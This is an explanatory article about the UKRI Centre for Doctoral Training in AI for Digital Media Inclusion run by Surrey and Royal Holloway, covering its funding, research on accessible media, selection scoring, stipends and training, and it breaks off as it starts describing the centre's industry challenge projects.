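# Doctoral training at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion

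## What is the centre, who runs it and who pays for it?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion is a PhD programme in the south-east of England. Its students study how artificial intelligence could make television, websites, games and other digital media usable by people who differ in age, language, neurodivergence (such as autism or dyslexia), or sensory or physical ability. Two universities run it: the University of Surrey, through its Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, and Royal Holloway, University of London, through a unit called StoryFutures. The money comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that awards most UK research grants. The centre dates from 2023 and took its first students in 2024, according to its entry in the research directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities. In *CDT for AI in Inclusive Digital Media* (2024), the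 Surrey Institute and StoryFutures plan up to 80 funded PhD places, in five yearly intakes, over eight years.

### How a CDT differs from an ordinary PhD

In a traditional British PhD, a student works with one supervisor, or sometimes two, on a single project for three or four years. Surrey's institute advertised a PhD of this kind starting in January 2023. The FindAPhD listing was for one place in the School of Law, with two supervisors, three years of funding and a subject the supervisors had already chosen. The listing mentions no year group or taught courses.

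A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits PhD students in yearly groups, called cohorts, and trains them together around one theme. When UKRI invited bids for new AI centres, it said a centre should take at least ten students a year and at least 50 over its life, and have around 20 to 40 experienced supervisors. Students get four years instead of three. They take a taught programme, formally assessed by the university, that covers technical skills as well as subjects such as management and responsible innovation. Throughout the four years, they learn from students in their own and other cohorts. Every student also gets some experience beyond the thesis, such as time at a company or in a laboratory abroad, and employers contribute to the research and the training.

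Each student still writes a thesis under supervision. The extra money pays for the rest of the programme, and UKRI asked bidders to show that their subject needed this and not just more PhDs. That case is fairly easy to make for accessible media, because someone who can train a model to simplify a news story may know very little about the people who would read the simpler version, while a colleague in the same cohort may know a lot.

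### Surrey's institute and StoryFutures

The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI draws its staff from across the university. Its technical core is in computer vision, speech and signal processing, computer science and mathematics, and other staff come from health, law, business, the arts and the social sciences. The institute uses "people-centred" to mean starting from what people need and working back to the technology. In its announcement of the award, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, the University of Surrey called the institute "number one in the UK", without giving a ranking, and credited it with over 35 years of research, a record that presumably belongs to older groups inside it. Adrian Hilton, the founding director, still heads the institute and also directs Surrey's Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing.

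StoryFutures is the UK's National Centre for Immersive Storytelling, meaning stories told through virtual reality, augmented reality and similar technology. Royal Holloway runs it with the National Film and Television School, using funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which is part of UKRI. In October 2023 StoryFutures was the preferred bidder to run the CoSTAR National Lab, a £51.1 million government investment in research facilities for the screen and performance industries. Surrey was a partner in that bid, so the two universities already had a connection when they applied for the CDT.

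Very roughly, Surrey brings the people who build the systems, and StoryFutures brings the people who make programmes and study how audiences respond to them. In slides for the u3a, a network of learning groups for older people, the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and StoryFutures list machine learning, vision, audio and linguistics on one side, and storytelling, inclusive design, media accessibility and psychology on the other. The technical side also includes law, business and social science, so the split isn't strictly between engineers and artists.

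### The 2023 competition and the money

UKRI gave advance notice of a competition for AI centres in November 2022. Bidders had until 23 February 2023 to submit an outline, according to UKRI's slides for applicants (UKRI, 2023). To limit the number of bids, UKRI let each university lead no more than two. Every bid had to address at least one of seven priority areas, which ranged from health and farming to defence. "Creative industries" and "responsible and trustworthy AI" were separate areas.

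After panels met on 25 and 26 April 2023, UKRI (2023) invited 32 of the outlines, including Hilton's, to the full stage. Hilton's team included Sabine Braun, Yi-Zhe Song and Andrew Rogoyski from Surrey, and James Bennett, Polly Dalton, Amanda Murphy and Angela Chan from Royal Holloway. The team proposed to train "future creative industry leaders" who could build media services that adapt to the person using them. They also argued that a shortage of people with both AI and creative skills was severely limiting the industry's growth. UKRI's one-page summary of the proposal gives no evidence for the shortage, though the full proposal may well have included some. The film producer David Puttnam recalled in *Surrey & StoryFutures* agreeing to help with the bid a few months before the result.

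On 31 October 2023 UKRI named the centre as one of 12 winners, based at 16 universities. The others included centres for digital healthcare at Imperial College London, the environment at Oxford, and agriculture and food at Lincoln. Royal Holloway (2023) announced the award the same day as a success for StoryFutures "alongside its partner University of Surrey", while Surrey's announcement put Surrey first.

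The 12 centres share £117 million. UKRI spent £100 million on an earlier set of 16 in 2018. It agreed to pay the new centres' full economic cost, which includes overheads such as buildings and administration as well as stipends and fees. UKRI reported a further £110 million from partners, either in cash or in kind, meaning staff time, equipment and the use of facilities. Its later list of the centres divides this into £71 million from some 370 outside organisations and £40 million, over a third of the total, from the universities that won the grants. UKRI does not say how much was cash, and the in-kind figures depend a good deal on how companies value their staff's time.

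The Surrey centre's share of the £117 million is unclear. UKRI gives no figure in the announcement, the list of centres or the summaries of the bids, Surrey gives none in its own announcement, and searches for the grant turn up no award value. Dividing the total by 12 would give a poor estimate because the centres differ in size. In their outlines, York planned for 60 students, Edinburgh's language-technology centre for more than 50, and Surrey for more than 80. Northumbria University, another winner, did publicise its award, which Bdaily's *Record funding enhances Northumbria's global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023) put at "up to £9m".

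### The eve of Bletchley

The announcement came the day before the AI Safety Summit, the meeting on the risks of AI that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The technology minister, Paul Scully, spent the day of the announcement looking at AI research at Surrey, according to the university's *Ministerial visit marks launch of transformative AI training programme*. The UK government made the 12 centres the main item in a set of AI skills measures, described in *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*. It acknowledged that it had already announced the £117 million, so the news was the names of the winners. Puttnam, writing that week, took the centre to be part of the government's "AI Safety campaign".

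The timing shows only how ministers chose to present the result. UKRI had planned the competition about a year earlier, with priority areas that included crop science and energy systems. The one real link to the summit's subject is the students' training. The government promised that every student in the 12 centres would be trained in responsible, trustworthy and safe AI, and UKRI had already made training in responsible innovation a condition of funding. But this training was required at a centre for agriculture as much as at one for media, and it doesn't make AI safety the research subject of either.

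The University of York's centre, funded in the same round, focuses on safety assurance, which means designing AI systems to be safe and checking that they stay safe as the systems and their surroundings change. Its outline gives the example of an AI service for cancer screening, which has to adapt to new medical knowledge and regional differences in care without putting patients at risk. The Surrey centre instead deals with technology that works as designed but that some people still can't use. Responsible AI at Surrey means attention to fairness, transparency, privacy and effects on people. These concerns partly overlap with York's, whose outline also raises health inequalities as a concern, but a student who wanted to work on the safety of autonomous systems would have applied to York.

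A proposal from King's College London for a centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence" reached the last 32 but was not among the 12 winners. One unsuccessful bid is weak evidence of how UKRI viewed AI safety, especially as several of the winners, such as Heriot-Watt's centre for dependable robotics, work on related problems.

### Who leads the centre

In October 2023 Surrey introduced Yi-Zhe Song, a computer vision professor, as the centre's "inaugural Director". The same announcement named Hilton as director of the institute. The centre's leadership soon changed. By May 2024 an advertisement carried by the UK Acoustics Network, *PhD Opportunities in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, listed Hilton and Polly Dalton as contacts. That December, Royal Holloway's guide for applicants, *UKRI AI* (2024), named Hilton as director and Dalton as co-director. Dalton had been StoryFutures'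 head of audiences when the centre won its funding, so the new pairing had one leader from each side of the partnership.

Neither university gave a reason for the change in these documents, and it may have been smaller than the titles suggest. Hilton had been the bid's principal investigator, the person responsible to the funder for a grant, since the outline stage, and UKRI's list of centres names Hilton as leader. Song stayed at the institute, and the University of Surrey's *People* page lists Song as one of the institute's three co-directors, with Braun and the epidemiologist Joaquin Prada.

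Hilton and Dalton are probably still in charge, but the document that gives their titles is two years old. As of December 2026, Surrey names no director on the centre's own page, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, or in the institute's staff list. Hilton was one of two contacts in the University of Surrey's late 2025 job advertisement, *Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) Programme Manager*.

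The manager's job was to run the centre's operations across both universities, on a contract until October 2028, around when the fifth and final cohort should arrive. Each university has a lead for relations with outside organisations. Royal Holloway's *UKRI AI* page lists Murphy for Royal Holloway and Rogoyski for Surrey.

### The institute's other doctoral routes

The institute had PhD students before the centre existed, and it still takes some by other routes. One earlier scheme is easily confused with the centre because Surrey called it the "Centre for Doctoral Training in People-Centred AI". According to the University of Surrey's *Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI studentships*, it offered studentships of three and a half years, starting on 1 October 2023, a month before UKRI named its winners. UKRI, the university or both funded them at the standard UKRI stipend (the tax-free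 living allowance, then £17,668 a year), with another £1,700 a year for exceptional candidates. Applicants picked up to two advertised projects and named the supervisor for each, which is closer to the traditional PhD than to the cohort model.

The Leverhulme Doctoral Scholarships Network for AI-Enabled Digital Accessibility (ADA) is the closest in subject to the UKRI centre. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research, gave it £2.15 million over eight years, according to the Epsom and Ewell Times' *Ada of Surrey inspires big AI project*. Braun directs it and the institute hosts it. ADA aims to make digital content accessible whatever a person's age, language, senses or mobility, which is close to the aim of the UKRI bid. Its emphasis differs somewhat, as it relies on Surrey's Centre for Translation Studies and includes work on machine translation for under-resourced languages, which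 have little data for a system to learn from. It also draws its expertise only from Surrey research groups. Students get four years of home or international fees, a stipend at UKRI's basic rate, and £10,000 for research and training, according to the University of Surrey's *Training, developing talent and upskilling*.

Surrey has also advertised single studentships, some of them unrelated to media. One, advertised alongside ADA, is a PhD on detecting damage in railway bridges. It covers home fees, the standard stipend of £20,780 for 2025/26 and £8,000 for research costs.

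The law PhD with a January 2023 start date came closer than any of these to the usual concerns of AI safety. Its supervisors, Mikolaj Firlej and Alireza Tamaddoni-Nezhad, wanted a lawyer, ideally with some computer science, to study how to regulate and enforce the means by which people keep control of AI systems. The student would map binding rules, such as data protection law, and softer ones, such as ethical guidelines, and would also interview people in industry. The institute funded the place, with a stipend of £15,609 at the 2021/22 rate. It is unclear whether anyone took it. Firlej is still at the institute as a lecturer in AI and regulation.

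## What does the centre mean by digital media inclusion, and what do its researchers study?

The centre's argument starts from the fact that people now reach many services through a screen or a speaker. In their slides for the u3a, the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and StoryFutures list education, health care, news, welfare, finance and government among the things that depend on digital media. A person who can't use the media loses part of the service too. Producers make most of this media in one form for everyone, with few ways to change it. Because audiences vary so much, that single form shuts some people out and leaves others uninterested. The centre thinks AI could adapt each item to the person using it.

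The argument's early steps are fairly safe, although the slides' phrase "one size fits all" is a bit strong, because broadcasters already provide subtitles, audio description (a spoken account of what is on screen) and some signed programmes. People have usually had to write, record or check each of these, so a broadcaster can afford only a few versions of a programme. The argument therefore depends on its last step, that AI can make many more versions cheaply and well enough. There is some evidence for this. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) cites tools that let blind people ask about an image and get an answer on demand, as well as progress on captions for deaf people and writing help for people with dyslexia.

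The centre's idea of inclusion covers more than access. Royal Holloway lists "preference" as a need alongside age and disability. The centre wants to help both a deaf viewer who can't follow the news without subtitles and a 20-year-old who can follow it but doesn't watch because it seems dull. It also wants to tackle "stigmatised narratives", meaning how media portrays people. Adapting a programme to each viewer does little about that, because the stereotype remains in the programme.

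### One news item, adapted three ways

Suppose a local news programme runs a two-minute video report on a flood warning, and three viewers need it in different forms.

One of them finds complicated sentences hard to follow. The AI has to turn the speech into text, work out what the viewer needs to know, and rewrite it in shorter sentences with common words, without dropping any conditions. "Residents near the river may have to leave if the water passes four metres" is awkward to read, but shortening it to "Leave your home" changes its meaning, and a model that shortens text can easily make that kind of mistake.

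Another viewer reads slowly and relies on subtitles. Speech recognition supplies the words and their timing, and the system then fits them to the viewer's reading speed. If the reporter speaks at 180 words a minute and the viewer reads comfortably at 120, the system has to cut a third of the words, or the subtitles will fall behind the picture.

The last viewer is deaf. Ordinary subtitles show only speech, but an alarm sounding behind the reporter may be the most important thing in the report. The AI has to separate the sounds, recognise the alarm, rank it above the wind noise, and describe it in a few words.

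When the centre advertised through the UK Acoustics Network in May 2024, its example projects included personalised subtitles and descriptions of sound, generating sound from pictures as an alternative to audio description, and using "object-based media" for neurodivergent audiences. An object-based broadcast keeps voice, music and effects separate instead of mixing them into one soundtrack, so the viewer's own device can, for example, turn down the music under a voice. Some adaptations of this kind need hardly any AI, but the producer has to supply the separate parts.

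### The £274 billion "purple pound"

The centre also tells companies that inclusion will make them money. In its 2023 announcement, the University of Surrey called inclusive media a way to increase audience size, loyalty and revenue. It put the "Purple pound" alone, meaning the spending power of disabled people and their households, at over £274 billion a year in the UK. Surrey gave no source, but the figure matches an estimate by the disability charity Scope of the total spending power of families with at least one disabled person. Scope based its estimate on the official Households Below Average Income dataset for 2017-18.

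Scope doesn't explain how it calculated its total, but it looks like a later estimate from the same series as the UK government's *The spending power of disabled people and their families in 2014/15* (2016). For that estimate, government statisticians added up a year's disposable income, after housing costs, for everyone in every household with a disabled adult or child. This gave 10.4 million households with an average of £23,900 each, or £249 billion in total, for 2014-15.

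So the £274 billion measures income. A non-disabled man's salary counts in full if his wife is disabled, and so does money the family will spend on food. The total also grows when more people report a disability. It rose from £212 billion in 2012-13 to £249 billion two years later, partly because the survey recorded 7% more households with a disabled member. Much older and newer figures also circulate. The BBC's *Why is the disabled pound purple?* traces an £80 billion figure partly to survey data from 2002-03, and The Canary, a campaigning news site, has criticised a £446 billion one.

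The Canary objects that such income totals ignore disabled people's extra living costs. Scope's *Disability Price Tag 2025* (2025) estimates that an average disabled household needs an extra £1,095 a month, or over £13,000 a year, to have the same standard of living as a non-disabled one.

Companies could still gain from reaching people they now lose. The useful figure would be how much more those people would watch, play or pay for if the media suited them, which is probably a very small part of £274 billion. The centre promises partners wider audiences and new markets on the University of Surrey's *Industry partnerships* page, but gives no figure. One question the centre's partners have asked is "What are the economics of inclusion and accessibility?"

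### Research themes and doctoral projects

The University of Surrey gives six research themes, and says the list isn't complete:

- media that adapts to the person using it
- generative AI designed with inclusion in mind
- tools for producing media, and the interfaces that creative people work with
- the ethics of AI in media, including whether it is fair and whether people can trust it
- media that supports health, wellbeing and people with different cognitive needs
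- AI that helps with learning, reading, communication and taking part in culture

The 2024 advertisement gave only personalisation and generative AI as examples of the areas students would work on, so the scope has probably widened since. The law firm Osborne Clarke, one of the centre's partners, said it helped choose the first priorities, which included AI literacy and guidance on digital inclusion for businesses and their lawyers. The centre still sets project areas in response to industry problems, and students then explore a topic with possible supervisors.

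Surrey also lists 15 current projects. None of the titles mentions deaf, blind or neurodivergent people, which is surprising given how the centre justifies its work. But titles are weak evidence, and the list is only a selection. A project on retrofitting old games with AI could well be about accessibility, and the 2024 advertisement was sent to acoustics researchers, so it was bound to mention hearing. Still, at least three of the 15 projects are about AI-generated images and two are about news avoidance, so the centre's researchers seem to study engagement and creative tools at least as much as access.

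Karyn Fleeting's project is one of two on news avoidance, and it focuses on under-25s. According to the University of Surrey's *Karyn Fleeting* page, Fleeting uses AI to search a large amount of data for themes and patterns that affect how audiences engage with news video, in order to recommend ways for publishers to reach their youngest viewers. Viewing data may show where a young viewer stopped watching a report, but it reveals little about people who never open the news. The other project ought to help with this, as it tries to define and measure news avoidance on services where algorithms choose what people see.

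Oberon Buckingham-West, who spent over ten years in audio engineering and game development, studies how to stop people losing creative skills when AI does the work for them. The University of Surrey's *Oberon Buckingham-West* page describes a system for complicated creative software, such as the game-making tools Unity and Unreal. It uses a screenshot and a short description of what the user is doing to predict which part of the screen is likely to change next. This guides the user, who still does the task. That is probably better than automation for someone learning the software, but a person who finds a mouse painful to use might well prefer the AI to do the clicking.

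Another project is on "adaptive and controllable representation" in generated images. Moharana and colleagues found many reasons to want this when they interviewed 25 AI practitioners at a large technology company, where the researchers also worked. A research manager who had tested an image generator described getting an angry old man in a wheelchair. A safety analyst saw a model add extra hands only to disabled people, and noticed that disabled people didn't appear at all unless the prompt mentioned disability. A research engineer found that particular training data had made an early model generate too many wheelchair users, but never tried to fix it because the change was complicated. Better controls could let users correct such pictures themselves, but wouldn't help users who accept the first picture they get.

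Kassie Headon works on AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to question it. Headon's University of Surrey page describes games and other immersive stories, set in the near future, that prompt players to consider how AI might shape their lives and whose interests it serves. Headon presented a workshop, *All Seeing Auditor*, at a conference in Leipzig. A separate project deals with AI literacy in journalism.

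In health care, one project aims to design explainable AI together with patients and radiologists. An explainable system gives reasons for its output that people can examine. A radiologist might want to see which part of a scan led to a finding, while a patient might want to know what the finding means. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to suit both, which is the same argument the centre makes about television.

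The centre's students have few publications, as expected given that the first of them began in 2024. The clearest example is a 2025 paper that Fleeting wrote with Minsak Nanang and Armin Mustafa, though it isn't about news. It covers using AI to generate archive metadata, the descriptions that make a collection searchable. The papers on Headon's page concern an archive of learning disability history and come from earlier work.

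A follow-up, *Catalogue-Grounded Multimodal Attribution for Museum Video under Resource and Regulatory Constraints* (Nanang, Hilton and Mustafa, 2026), deals with museum video that can't be searched because nobody has catalogued it. It uses an open AI model to draft catalogue entries for video shot in galleries, and ties them to the museum's existing database because a model working without one could invent a plausible artist or title. Hilton is an author, and the centre's list includes a project on heritage archives, but that isn't enough to count the paper as the centre's own.

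### The partners' questions

The slides for the u3a include ten questions that partners sent to the centre. Several are about opportunities, such as what new media formats AI could create and whether it can convert any sense into any other. Others concern weak points in the argument, including how to identify and adapt to target audiences, and whether to do so.

A service can let viewers choose simpler subtitles, or it can guess who needs them from behaviour, such as how often a viewer pauses. Guessing saves the viewer some effort, but it will sometimes be wrong, and many people wouldn't want a television company drawing conclusions about their disability. Güven, Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Support of Diversity and Inclusion*, warn against "enforced inclusion". They discuss SignON, a project on automatic translation between signed and spoken languages, and argue that such translation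 should be one of several options for the people in the conversation to choose from, and that policymakers shouldn't impose it, especially on marginalised groups. For media, this suggests offering every version to everyone. That is probably the right default, although a long menu of settings is itself a barrier for some of the people the centre wants to reach.

Partners also asked how to maintain privacy and security. Letting viewers choose their settings doesn't solve this, because a record of those settings can reveal a disability. One solution is to store the settings on the viewer's television or phone. The broadcaster then sends everyone the same parts, and the device assembles the right version. But this may conflict with the partners' wish to understand better what audiences want, since a company that hopes to grow its audience will want data about it.

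Developers also need data. The practitioners Moharana and colleagues interviewed reported gaps in data about disabled users, and the SignON team found too little sign-language data to train modern translation models. Researchers can collect data from consenting volunteers, as SignON did with deaf signers, but this is slow.

Moharana and colleagues found that guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI sometimes contradict each other. For instance, a blind viewer may want to know what a person on screen looks like, but a rule against guessing anyone's race or gender could prevent that description.

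Simplification is a common aim among the partners, who also asked how to adapt a work while keeping its maker's intent. A simplified flood report mainly needs to keep the facts right. Drama is harder because a writer may want a line to be ambiguous, and simplifying it means picking one meaning. Even a caption such as "ominous music" can fix a mood that the composer may have wanted to leave in doubt. Makers could approve each version, but that would bring back much of the cost that AI was supposed to remove.

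The centre doesn't answer these questions in the slides. Its general approach is to have creative companies, user groups and researchers design the work together, and it asked for u3a volunteers to help define problems and assess the students' solutions. This should reveal when nobody enjoys a simplified drama, but it helps less when a viewer wants a plainer version and the writer objects. The viewer probably has the better claim, at least if they couldn't otherwise follow the work at all, since the original stays available to everyone else.

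## How are students chosen, paid and grouped into cohorts?

Settling arguments like these takes people from several disciplines, so the centre chooses each year's students partly as a group. The last of its five intakes is due to start in 2028 and, with four years of funding, should finish in 2032. The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and StoryFutures planned for "up to 80" students, and the University of Surrey now says "over 80". Each intake should therefore have about 16 students, above UKRI's minimum of ten.

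Neither university's recruitment pages give the number of students who started in 2024, 2025 or 2026, or a breakdown by discipline. If all three intakes had been full, the centre would have about 48 students now and room for about 32 more. Surrey's partial list of 15 projects suggests that the centre has at least 15 students, and probably more.

Mark Plumbley advertised the first intake on the AUDITORY mailing list on 14 May 2024, with applications due by 30 May for a start that October. Given this tight schedule, the cohort may well have been smaller than 16.

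### Applying for 2025 entry

Royal Holloway's guide for students starting in October 2025 gives the fullest account of the selection process. Applicants filled in an application form and a diversity monitoring form online, and emailed a two-page CV and a case study of up to 600 words. The deadline was originally 31 January 2025, but Royal Holloway later gave it as 28 February.

The case study had to present one idea for using AI to make digital media more inclusive. It had three parts of up to 200 words each:

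- an overview of the idea
- its likely effect on inclusion
- the technical and other difficulties of making it work

In the case study, an applicant might have proposed an app that describes a football match to a blind fan, explained what the fan would gain over radio commentary, and admitted that the description might lag behind the play. Staff marked the case study on its fit to the brief, its clarity, and how critically the applicant assessed the idea. Applicants didn't have to research the idea in detail.

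This takes much less work than the research proposal that many British PhD applicants write. It suits a centre that sets the project areas itself and assigns students to them after selection. It also suits applicants from outside AI, who might have a good idea about audiences but couldn't yet plan four years of technical work.

Shortlisted applicants attended a workshop in March, either at Surrey or online. After an introduction to the centre, they worked in small interdisciplinary groups, and each group proposed a way to use AI to make a media experience inclusive. A panel then interviewed each applicant about their motivation, their ability to work across disciplines, and their case study.

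The centre planned to announce its decisions in late March or early April. Successful applicants got a provisional offer from the centre and discussed whether they preferred to be based at Surrey or Royal Holloway. They then made a formal PhD application to that university, which checked that their academic and language qualifications met its ordinary entry requirements before making the official offer.

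### The scoring

At least two members of staff considered each written application. Academic achievement and relevant experience counted for 50%, motivation and the case study for 30%, and fit with a multidisciplinary cohort, including teamwork, for 20%.

Two invented applicants, a linguist and a computer scientist, are each marked out of 100 on three criteria. The linguist gets 80 for academic record and experience, 60 for motivation and case study, and 90 for fit, for a weighted total of 40 + 18 + 18, or 76. The computer scientist gets 95, 60 and 40, for a total of 47.5 + 18 + 8, or 73.5. The linguist ranks higher despite the weaker academic record, and even 100 for academic record and experience would only bring the computer scientist level.

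In practice, fit may count for more than its 20% weighting. Most serious applicants for a funded PhD have good degrees, so their academic scores probably fall within a narrow range. If their fit scores vary widely, differences in fit will often determine who gets through.

These weights applied to the written application. The centre then made its final decision by combining the case study score with scores from the selection day, but the guide doesn't give the weights for that stage. Teamwork probably counted for more there, since staff had by then watched the applicants work in a group.

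The centre has a good reason to choose students this way, because they do group projects for outside partners alongside their own research. A student who can't explain a model to a psychologist, or won't listen to one, holds up the rest of the group. An ordinary PhD supervisor can take a brilliant student who prefers to work alone, and should probably do so fairly often.

A drawback for applicants is that their chances depend partly on who else applies, since the workshop's purpose, according to Royal Holloway, is to select "balanced cohorts". A strong computer scientist might be rejected in a year when twenty others apply and get in easily the next. A single group exercise is also fairly weak evidence of how someone will work with colleagues for four years.

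### The round now open

Applications for the fourth intake, which starts in 2027, close at 4pm on 18 December 2026. Surrey plans to hold recruitment workshops and interviews in January 2027, so it seems to be keeping the two main parts of the selection day.

The 50/30/20 weights may no longer apply. In its *Programme* for October 2026 entry, the University of Surrey warned that the selection process "will likely change". Its current page describes the process only in general terms, as a way to understand applicants' potential, ideas and motivation. The 2025 guide is still a good indication of what the centre looks for, but it is worth checking the current instructions before writing a case study.

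The new deadline is more than four months earlier in the cycle than the previous one. UK applicants for 2026 entry had until 2 May, five months before the start, though Surrey could close applications earlier if it reached its target. Surrey gives no reason for the change, but it may be related to the government scheme that now pays part of many students' stipends. The scheme's original guidance was for students to apply in autumn and early winter.

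### Stipends and TechFirst

The centre has always advertised more than the UKRI minimum stipend. The first version of the 2025 guide added £4,000 a year to the 2024–25 minimum of £19,237. The later version added the same amount to the 2025–26 minimum of £20,780. The University of Nottingham's *Doctoral Training Programmes* confirms that £20,780 is the 2025–26 rate, although Royal Holloway labels it as the 2024–25 rate in one place.

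| Academic year | Students | UKRI minimum | Centre's supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | All | £19,237 | £4,000 | £23,237 |
| 2025–26 | All | £20,780 | £4,000 | £24,780 |
| 2027–28 | International | £21,805 | £4,000 | £25,805 |
| 2027–28 | Home, with TechFirst | – | – | £30,000 |

The international figure for 2027–28 will probably rise. *UKRI PhD Stipend Increase 2026*, on the careers site AcademicJobs, gives £21,805 as the minimum for 2026–27, so Surrey seems to be using this year's rate until UKRI sets the next one. Another AcademicJobs article, *The UKRI PhD Stipend Increase*, projects £22,437 for 2027–28. That would make the total £26,437 and cut the gap between home and international students from £4,195 to £3,563.

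The £30,000 comes partly from TechFirst, a government programme that pays for technology training from secondary school upwards. Its PhD support, first called TechExpert, was originally for 500 home students starting in 2026. The government has since raised this to 1,000 over two intakes, according to *TechFirst PhD Support* (2026). Students get a top-up of up to £10,000 a year, along with other support. The government chose programmes for the 2026 intake mainly for their relevance to six "frontier technologies", and the Surrey centre presumably qualified for its work on AI rather than media.

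The £10,000 top-up is worth less than its face value to a student at this centre. A £30,000 stipend is £8,195 above the current UKRI minimum, but the centre already pays students outside the scheme £4,000 above that minimum. The gain is therefore £4,195, which is the gap with international students. Because a stipend is tax-free, £30,000 is worth about as much as a salary of £37,000.

The centre was also on the government's earlier list, *TechExpert*, so home students who started in 2026 could get a top-up too. It is unclear how much this centre paid them. Students who started in 2024 or 2025 seem to have missed out, since Northumbria University's *Apply for a PhD* describes the pilot as open only to the 2026/27 cohort. Because the centre trains students together, those working on the same group project may have stipends that differ by several thousand pounds, depending on when they started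 and where they come from.

The extra £4,195 comes with extra work. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025) requires students at another centre in the scheme to spend up to ten days a year on activities such as promoting technology careers. Northumbria has the same limit, and its activities include networking and work with industry. For 2027, the University of Bristol's *Funding* makes outreach to "inspire the next generation" compulsory. Surrey mentions only "wider training and networking opportunities", but its students will probably have similar duties.

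Surrey doesn't say how many top-ups it has. The government's list has 39 doctoral programmes, so an even split of 500 places a year would give each about 13. That would cover every home student in an intake of 16 if at least three of the 16 were international students. But programmes differ in size, and the government may not split the places evenly.

Surrey names the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) as the department in charge of TechFirst, which is probably right, but the change is recent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded the original doctoral pilot, and DSIT's *TechFirst* (2025) still named DSIT after an update in May 2026. In July the government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments. Its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, doesn't mention TechFirst, but by October DCMS was publicising the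 programme. In DCMS's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), the minister, Lisa Nandy, called it "our TechFirst youth programme". This is good evidence that DCMS now runs the schools part of TechFirst, and somewhat weaker evidence that it runs the PhD part.

### International places

International students can apply, but they compete for fewer places. For 2026 entry, Surrey called its overseas quota "limited", without giving a number, and recommended applying early. AcademicJobs puts UKRI's limit at 30% of places. That would allow four international students a year if applied to each intake of 16, or 24 in total if applied across the centre's 80 places.

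UKRI funding is another constraint because it covers tuition only at the home rate, according to Nottingham. AcademicJobs lists UKRI's minimum fee level as £5,238 for 2026–27. Universities usually charge international students several times as much, so someone has to pay the difference or waive it. Funding in the 2025 guide covered only home fees, but Surrey now promises to cover international students' fees in full. This makes an offer much more useful to someone without savings, though each international place probably costs the universities more than a home one.

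A student's fee status, home or international, depends largely on residence and immigration status, so some foreign nationals living in the UK count as home students.

### Diversity in recruitment

The centre made fairly modest promises about recruitment. In Royal Holloway's guide, it commits to using selectors trained in equality, diversity and inclusion and to following the university's equal opportunities policy, but the guide sets no target for disabled students, women or any other group. Surrey also says there is "no single route" into the centre and welcomes applicants from a wide range of academic backgrounds. The centre thus considers diversity of discipline directly when selecting students, through the score for fit, but only monitors personal characteristics.

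Applicants can leave the questions on the second online form unanswered or choose "prefer not to say", and the answers play no part in the assessment. The centre stores the answers apart from names and contact details, though a few staff can link the two. It reports the answers to UKRI and uses them to evaluate its own practices.

The recruitment pages give no results from this monitoring. The centre has a fair reason not to publish a breakdown of each cohort, because in a group of 16 the figures could easily identify the one student with a particular disability. The centre could avoid this by combining data from several years. The most useful figures would be the proportions of disabled and non-disabled applicants who reached the workshop and then got an offer, because they would show whether a stage of the process disadvantaged some people.

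The group task is the stage most worth checking, because working quickly with strangers is harder for many autistic people and for deaf people who have to follow several voices at once. The centre particularly needs both groups' experience. The online option may help some of them. The 2025 guide mentions no other adjustments, although British universities have a legal duty to make reasonable ones for disabled applicants. Sending out the task in advance would be an easy improvement, if the centre doesn't already do it.

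The 2025 scholarships were for full-time students, but Surrey now also offers the £30,000 stipend pro rata for part-time study. This should slightly widen the pool of applicants to include people who can't study full-time because of a health condition or caring responsibilities, provided they can live on the smaller stipend.

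## What does the training consist of, and how do the industry projects work?

The University of Surrey wants all the centre's students, whatever subject they come from, to understand fundamental AI science, inclusive design and creative-industry practice, and to be able to lead responsible AI research and innovation.

Fundamental AI science covers how models learn from data and why they go wrong. A student from the arts should be able to tell whether a captioning system fails because its training data included too few Glaswegian speakers or because the microphone was bad, but doesn't need to invent a new kind of model.

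Inclusive design means planning for people's differences from the start, preferably with those people, instead of fixing a product afterwards. If a game designer decides early on that a sound will never be the only warning of an attack, deaf players won't need a special version.

Creative-industry practice covers how people make, pay for and deliver media. An editor who gets the final cut the night before broadcast, for example, can't use a model that takes a week to describe a programme.

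Responsible research and innovation means asking, before and during a project, whom the work might harm and who should have a say in it, and then changing the work if necessary. It is the only strand for which the objective includes leadership as well as understanding.

### Courses and placements

The centre has no public syllabus, and its web pages list no modules, exams or placements. UKRI requires an assessed taught programme, so the centre presumably has one. Headon, the student who works on AI literacy, looked forward to "the AI training" in a comment on the University of Surrey's page for the centre, but didn't describe it. Students may be able to get extra money for training related to their research.

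UKRI's (2023) outline is slightly more specific. It includes training in equality, diversity and inclusion for everyone in the centre, including its leaders and supervisors. Students would also learn teamwork and leadership in their cohorts, and get support to become "ambassadors" for ethics and inclusion in AI. Most of this belongs to the fourth strand. The outline doesn't explain how a linguist would learn machine learning, or how a computer scientist would learn to work with a film crew.

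Some rival bids gave more detail in the same short format. Warwick planned taught modules in the first year of its centre for offshore energy, followed by time at a company. Nottingham planned placements, a yearly conference where students would present their work to partners, and a professional skills retreat. Surrey's teaching may be just as thorough, but applicants may want to ask how much mathematics or programming they would have to do before they apply.

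UKRI requires students to gain experience beyond the thesis. The centre advertises no placements, so its group projects with industry may be the main way it provides this experience.

### A challenge project, step by step

The centre calls these group projects "challenges". The University of Surrey's *Partnering with the Creative Industries* describes four steps: a partner brings a problem, staff help define its scope, researchers work on it with the partner, and the partner receives the results.

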